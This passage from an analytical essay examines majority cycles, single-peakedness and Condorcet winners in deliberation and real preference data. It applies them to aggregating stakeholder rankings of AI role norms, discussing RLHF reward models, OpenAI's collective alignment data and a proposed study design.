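Discussion tended to bring groups closer to single-plateaued preferences, a version of single-peakedness that allows ties among a person's top options. But when people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences rather than remove them.

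A small example shows how this can happen. Three forum members start with these rankings:

- Member 1 ranks remove, label, leave, and has a bias of 0.9.
- Member 2 ranks label, remove, leave, and has a bias of 2/3.
- Member 3 ranks leave, remove, label.

Nobody ranks "remove" last, so the profile is single-peaked, and "remove" is the Condorcet winner. Now member 3 speaks. Use swap distance, the number of pairs ordered differently, and ignore the square root, which doesn't affect the choice. Member 2's ranking is the exact reverse of member 3's, so the distance between them is 3. For member 2, the options are:

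| Pairs reversed | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 × 0² + 1/3 × 3² | 3 |
| 1 | 2/3 × 1² + 1/3 × 2² | 2 |
| 2 | 2/3 × 2² + 1/3 × 1² | 3 |
| 3 | 2/3 × 3² + 1/3 × 0² | 6 |

Member 2 therefore reverses one pair. Reversing "label" and "remove" is as good as reversing "remove" and "leave", so in the model the listener picks one at random. If member 2 reverses "remove" and "leave", the new ranking is label, leave, remove. Member 1 is only two reversals away from member 3 but is too biased to move, because staying put gives a lower total (0.4) than reversing one pair (1). The three members then hold the rankings from the forum's original cycle. If the discussion ended there, a single announcement would have turned a single-peaked profile into a majority cycle.

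Sahrani objects that these simulated people only announce verdicts and never discuss what the options are like, so the model leaves out meta-agreement. In Sahrani's own model, people also exchange beliefs about where political candidates stand on several policies. Sahrani calibrated it with data from America in One Room, a deliberation experiment, and found that adding meta-agreement could reduce cycles and increase S. This suggests stakeholders should discuss what each norm would do before they announce which one they prefer. But the simulation has meta-agreement built in, so it can't establish that real people reach it.

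The simulations also differ from the polls in how groups become orderly. In Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy's *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, simulated people typically reach a consensus or hold very similar rankings after about three rounds. Participants in the Deliberative Polls became more single-peaked without generally agreeing more on the best option. The finding about bias may therefore not apply to moderated discussions, where people can learn how the options differ without adopting each other's opinions.

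Rafiee Rad and colleagues also found that speaking first gives a person a large advantage. In simulated groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was closest, or tied for closest, to the final group ranking in 35% to 37% of runs. The figure was about 8% for people who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight with others. Gains in single-plateauedness were often larger when the first speaker's advantage was stronger, so a group's rankings may become more orderly partly because members follow whoever spoke first. Designers can reduce this risk by having stakeholders rank the norms privately before anyone speaks, and by splitting them into several groups with different first speakers. The New Haven poll had sixteen small groups, so one early speaker is unlikely to have produced the gain on revenue sharing.

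## What preference data show about cycles and domain conditions

Every issue in the Deliberative Polls had a Condorcet winner, although S was well below 1. In larger collections of rankings too, real groups hardly ever meet the conditions that guarantee a transitive majority ranking, yet most of them have one option that beats all the others. So the absence of majority cycles over the norms for an AI role doesn't show that the role has given people a common axis.

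### How seldom real rankings meet the conditions

Bredereck and colleagues write that real elections are "almost never" single-peaked, value-restricted, group-separable or single-crossing. They attribute this to maverick voters, whose rankings depend on something that other people ignore. They give no figures, but Elkind and colleagues cite a 2017 count in which no profile of strict rankings in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, was single-peaked.

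Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, assembled 7,582 further "elections", mostly from sports, music charts and statistical indicators. In their tennis data, for instance, the players are the candidates and each weekly ranking is a vote. They drew 500 standardised elections, each with 15 candidates and 30 votes, from each of 12 datasets. Of these 6,000 elections, 1.3% were single-peaked, 1.6% group-separable and 2.3% single-crossing. Almost all the elections that met any of these conditions came from boxing rankings, which barely change from week to week.

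Most of the other elections were not close to single-peaked either. In the median election, 23 of the 30 votes had to be removed before the rest fitted one axis, so S was about 0.23. Only a quarter of the elections had an S of 0.4 or more. Boehmer and Schaar also describe earlier work on two sets of more than 10,000 votes from the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates. S was below 0.05 in both. The Irish votes came much closer to a version of single-peakedness with two axes, but a second axis removes the guarantee against cycles, as we saw with the hospital's two settings.

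How close preferences are to single-peaked can depend as much on who votes as on what they rank. Boehmer and Schaar built two sets of elections from Spotify's charts, both ranking songs. When the votes were one country's daily charts over a month, removing five or fewer of the 15 songs made half the elections single-peaked. When the votes were different countries' charts for the same day, making any election single-peaked required removing at least nine songs or 21 votes. Similarly, a narrow AI role's stakeholders could have preferences further from single-peaked if they came from many countries than if they came from one community.

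Boehmer and Schaar found value restriction quite often, contradicting Bredereck and colleagues. The way Boehmer and Schaar sampled votes probably contributed to this result. They drew the 30 votes with replacement, often from fewer than 20 originals, so many votes were copies. A profile with fewer different rankings is less likely to contain a combination that violates value restriction.

Value restriction is less likely to hold in a large public. Suppose at least 1% of people hold each of the six rankings of three norms. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the chance that a particular ranking is missing is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Value restriction requires a missing ranking from each of the two cycles, which is even less likely.

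### How often one option beats all the others

In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots. Their averages for the online polls cover only those that had a Condorcet winner.

| Collection | Elections | Average options | Average voters | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% |
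| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.6% |

The American collection includes 28 officer elections at the American Psychological Association, all with a Condorcet winner. But Boehmer and Schaar report that Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found no evidence of restricted domains in five-candidate presidential elections there.

The online polls had more options and far fewer voters. Some polls without a Condorcet winner may have had ties rather than cycles, since an even split is much more likely among 30 people than among 70,000. A panel of a few dozen stakeholders would be more like these polls than a public election.

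Both American exceptions were close. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If 24 voters who ranked Manigo just above Hutchinson had reversed the two, Hutchinson would have beaten both rivals. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters, one candidate in the cycle beat another by only 15 votes, so eight such reversals would have eliminated the cycle.

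Of Boehmer and Schaar's standardised elections, 86% had a Condorcet winner. The figure was around 96% in the datasets where votes were most alike and 37% in the one where they differed most, which ranked cities by indicators of quality of life. Those indicators often conflict, because big cities tend to have both better access to health care and more pollution. On average, two votes in that dataset disagreed on 49 of the 105 pairs of cities, compared with 27 across all datasets and the 52.5 expected from random rankings. In these data, groups that disagreed less had Condorcet winners more often, though that isn't always so.

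Full majority rankings are often transitive too. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) examined 354 sets of majority results from PrefLib in which no two options tied, and 294 of them (83%) contained no cycle.

A Condorcet winner helps only if the voting rule picks it. In Burlington, Vermont, in 2009, Andy Montroll would have beaten every other candidate for mayor head to head, but instant runoff elected Bob Kiss. The Borda count also picked the Condorcet winner in only 77% of the cases where one existed in Boehmer and Schaar's Formula 1 data. Since the usual scoring model in RLHF orders answers by their Borda scores, it could rank another answer above one that beats every other by majority vote, even where majorities never cycle.

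### Why cycles can be rare when the conditions fail

The political scientist Richard Niemi showed in 1969 that cycles become less likely as more people's rankings fit a common axis, and that the risk can be small in a large group even when a sizeable minority doesn't fit. To see why, suppose a share s of the public has rankings that are single-peaked on the forum's axis of leave, label, remove, split evenly among the four such rankings. Everyone else is split evenly between the two rankings that put "label" last.

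Three of the four single-peaked rankings place "label" above "leave", and neither of the two rankings that are not single-peaked does. So 3s/4 of the public prefers "label" to "leave", and by symmetry the same share prefers "label" to "remove". Both shares are majorities if s is more than two thirds. If s is 75%, so that a quarter of the public does not fit the axis, each majority is 56.25%. In a random sample of 1,001 people, the chance that "label" loses at least one of the two contests is then less than 1 in 10,000.

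The even spread matters, since the earlier forum of 101 members had a cycle even though S was above 0.99.

Scott Feld and Bernard Grofman extended Niemi's idea in the 1980s by letting opposite rankings cancel. Someone who ranks "remove, label, leave" and someone who ranks "leave, label, remove" cast opposite votes on every pair of options, so dropping both voters doesn't change any margin. Regenwetter and colleagues use the term "net value restriction" for a profile that is value-restricted after all such pairs of voters are dropped.

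Suppose 101 forum members hold these rankings:

| Ranking | Members | Opposite ranking | Members | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove, label, leave | 20 | leave, label, remove | 26 | 6 for leave, label, remove |
| label, leave, remove | 24 | remove, leave, label | 10 | 14 for label, leave, remove |
| leave, remove, label | 12 | label, remove, leave | 9 | 3 for leave, remove, label |

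The full profile contains all six rankings, so it is neither single-peaked nor value-restricted. S is 79/101, or 0.78. After cancellation, 23 members remain and none of them ranks "remove" best, so net value restriction holds. Among those 23, "label" beats "leave" by 14 to 9 and "remove" by 20 to 3, while "leave" beats "remove" by 23 to 0. These margins of 5, 17 and 23 are the same among all 101 members. For example, "label" beats "leave" by 53 to 48 in the full profile.

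Net value restriction is much easier to satisfy than value restriction. When all six rankings of three options are equally likely in a large group, cancelling opposite rankings leaves one from each of the three opposite pairs, with equal probability for either. The three remaining rankings all belong to the same cycle with probability 1/4, so net value restriction holds about 75% of the time. In some of the other 25% of cases, one remaining ranking outnumbers the other two combined and becomes the majority ranking, so only 8.8% of large random groups have a cycle.

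Cancellation can occur without a public split into two hostile camps. Such splits seem to be unusual, as Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing a Map of Elections* that real elections rarely resemble one. They also call the model in which all rankings are equally likely highly unrealistic, although many experiments use it.

Net value restriction depends on how many people hold each ranking, so a designer can't infer it from a role's description. The forum's three equal groups don't satisfy it because no member's ranking is the reverse of another's, so no rankings cancel out.

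### A theorem that predicts cycles among AI responses

A result about language models appears to point the other way. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles become nearly certain as the number of candidate responses grows. If m labelers rank n responses, and both numbers are at least three, then

probability of a majority cycle ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

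where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A reward model of the kind RLHF uses gives each response a single score, and scores cannot go round in a circle. Liu and colleagues conclude that such models cannot fully represent people's preferences.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each labeler has a strict ranking of all the responses.
- The labelers' rankings are independent draws from the same distribution.
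- That distribution either makes all rankings equally likely or follows a Luce model, with weights that stay between two fixed positive limits.

In a Luce model, each response has a weight that reflects its popularity. A labeler chooses the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on. With weights of 3 for "leave", 2 for "label" and 1 for "remove", the probability of the ranking "leave, remove, label" is 3/6 × 1/3, or 1/6.

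When all rankings are equally likely, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Suppose three labelers rank the responses, which are divided into separate sets of three. Each set has a 1 in 18 chance of containing a cycle, independently of the other sets. Thirty responses make ten sets, and the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)^10, or 56%. With 300 responses, it is 0.3%.

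A role that imposed a common axis would violate the third assumption. Both kinds of distribution, with any positive weights, give every ranking some chance, including those with a valley, such as leave, remove, label. If all labelers' rankings were single-peaked on one axis, an odd number of labelers would never produce a cycle, however many responses they ranked. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether narrow roles prevent cycles, because it assumes that every ranking is possible.

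It also keeps the number of labelers fixed while the number of responses grows. This suits chatbot training, where a prompt has countless possible answers and few people compare them. A role with five candidate norms and thousands of stakeholders is the reverse. In a Luce model, most of the population prefers whichever of two responses has the larger weight, so the population has no majority cycle when all the weights differ. Cycles arise because small panels misrepresent the population. If one response has 20% more weight than another, 54.5% of people prefer it. Most members of a three-person panel will prefer the other response 43% of the time, but with a panel of 1,001 this happens only about once in 500.

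Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite the theorem as if the number of labelers were what grew. Their own result concerns how finely a reward model distinguishes responses. If majorities form a cycle over three responses but the model treats two of them as identical, it cannot represent the cycle, and it loses information about how those two differ. A more detailed model recovers that information but has to fit one set of scores to the cycle. The same would happen with role norms, where a designer who merges "label with a neutral note" and "label with a warning" into one option may hide a cycle that the longer list would reveal.

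### Conflict inside the assistant role

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) collected rankings of how a general assistant should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best behaviour is open to dispute. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their choices, and rated criteria for a good answer.

The study compared these rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement between people and one model's reading of the document, not agreement among people.

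*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria from the same study. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts, an average of 15.4 per prompt. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own.

The criteria often conflict within a single prompt. When a user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants want the answer to avoid religious commentary unless asked, but also to include relevant Islamic context. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the criteria with positive ratings include presenting both sides and taking a clear, one-sided stance. Some of these positive or negative ratings reflect very few people, because when a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it.

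So the assistant role does not remove disagreement about good conduct, even after a specific request has fixed the subject. But this disagreement doesn't necessarily produce cycles. If people disagreed only about whether to take a side, two opposite rankings of the responses could express the disagreement, and those rankings would be single-peaked. Three criteria can be enough to produce a cycle, and here there are fifteen, but we can't tell from the conflicts alone how people combine the criteria into rankings.

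Neither publication reports a test for cycles, single-peakedness or value restriction. In a follow-up with 982 participants, Hitzig and colleagues measured rater agreement as the share of pairs of raters who preferred the same response when shown two. That share cannot be used to detect a cycle. In the forum's cycle, each option wins its contest by two to one, so two members chosen at random from a large membership agree on a given pair of options 5/9 of the time. They would agree just as often if the margins were the same but there were no cycle.

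The follow-up also built a crowd ranking for each prompt by averaging the positions people gave each response. This is equivalent to a Borda count, so it would hide any cycle. Scores based on the full set of criteria matched this crowd ranking on 75% of pairs, but matched individual raters' choices only a little over 60% of the time. So a crowd ranking can be fairly predictable even when individuals differ a good deal.

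In any reanalysis, the rankings may conflict more than they would over typical chatbot answers, because the original researchers had models write responses that expressed different opinions. About 17 people rated each criterion on average, which suggests that each prompt had a small panel. With four options, S is always at least 1/3, but the best of the 12 axes would fit about half of 17 random rankings, so an S of 0.5 would not be evidence of a shared scale.

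Other researchers could count the cycles because OpenAI published the individual rankings. Most RLHF data record only comparisons between two responses, which can reveal a cycle but not whether people's rankings fit a common axis. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two populations. In the first, all six rankings of three options are equally common. In the second, half the people hold one ranking and half hold its reverse. Every pairwise vote is a tie in both, but S is 2/3 in the first and 1 in the second.

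Dong, Yu and Poupart analysed some human comparisons of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench dataset and measured how badly a single set of scores fits them. The fit can be poor even when majority preferences contain no cycle. If two thirds of people prefer a to b, and two thirds prefer b to c, the usual scoring formula predicts that 80% prefer a to c. If the true figure is 70%, no set of scores fits all three results exactly, but the majority preferences are still transitive.

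### A test of narrow against broad roles

Testing the role hypothesis requires full rankings of norms, with the same number of norms and raters in every role. Otherwise, preferences in one role could look more orderly just because there were fewer norms to rank or fewer raters. Five norms and 101 raters per role would be practical.

The cleanest comparison would use the same norms in both kinds of role. For example, an assistant that receives a request that might be harmful could answer, answer with a warning, ask about the purpose, hand the request to a person, or refuse. Researchers could randomly assign half the raters to rank these norms for a general assistant and half to rank them for an assistant that only handles one pharmacy's prescriptions. Any systematic difference would then come from the role, not from the wording of the norms or the kind of people who answered. Repeating this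 with many lists of norms would show whether the difference is general.

Designers should build each list by drawing five norms at random from stakeholders' own proposals. If the designers wrote five norms that differed only in strictness, they would supply the common axis themselves. They should merge near-duplicates before anyone knows which role a list will serve, because the number of distinctions on a list affects the number of cycles.

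For each role, the researchers would report these measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result if rankings were random |
|---|---|---|
| S | Share of raters who fit the best of the 60 axes | About 0.2 with 101 raters |
| Closeness to value restriction | For each set of three norms, the largest share of raters whose rankings are value-restricted, averaged over the ten sets | About 0.74 with 101 raters |
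| No Condorcet winner | Share of roles in which no norm beats all the others | About 25% |
| Clear cycles | Share of roles with a cycle in which every majority is at least 55% | Found by simulation |

Value restriction should be measured by degree because one careless rater can break the exact condition. For three norms, the researchers make the group value-restricted by dropping the raters who hold the least common ranking in each of the two cycles. In the cancellation example, this removes 12 members from the forum's cycle and 9 from the opposite one, leaving 80 of 101, or 0.79. The threshold for clear cycles follows Dong, Yu and Poupart, who count a cycle only if each majority exceeds one half by a set margin. This threshold would exclude a cycle like the one in Minneapolis, which a few voters could have broken.

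Random rankings are a weak baseline because a role might make one norm very popular, which would raise S and reduce cycles without giving people a common axis. A second baseline should therefore keep each norm's popularity and remove any other structure. The researchers could fit a Luce model to the rankings for each role, simulate many panels of 101 from it, and compare the real S with the simulated values. The real S would suggest a common axis only if it were higher than popularity could explain.

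Errors also limit how high S can go. If everyone shared an axis but 10% of raters answered at random, S would be only about 0.91. Asking some raters to rank the same norms again a week later would show how much of the shortfall is noise.

Cycles will probably be too rare for a useful comparison of their frequency in broad and narrow roles. If 10% of broad roles and 5% of narrow ones lacked a Condorcet winner, the researchers would need about 430 roles of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. S is a matter of degree in every role, so a difference in S might be detectable with far fewer roles. If cycles were equally rare in both kinds of role and S did not differ, the narrowness of the role would not be what prevents cycles.
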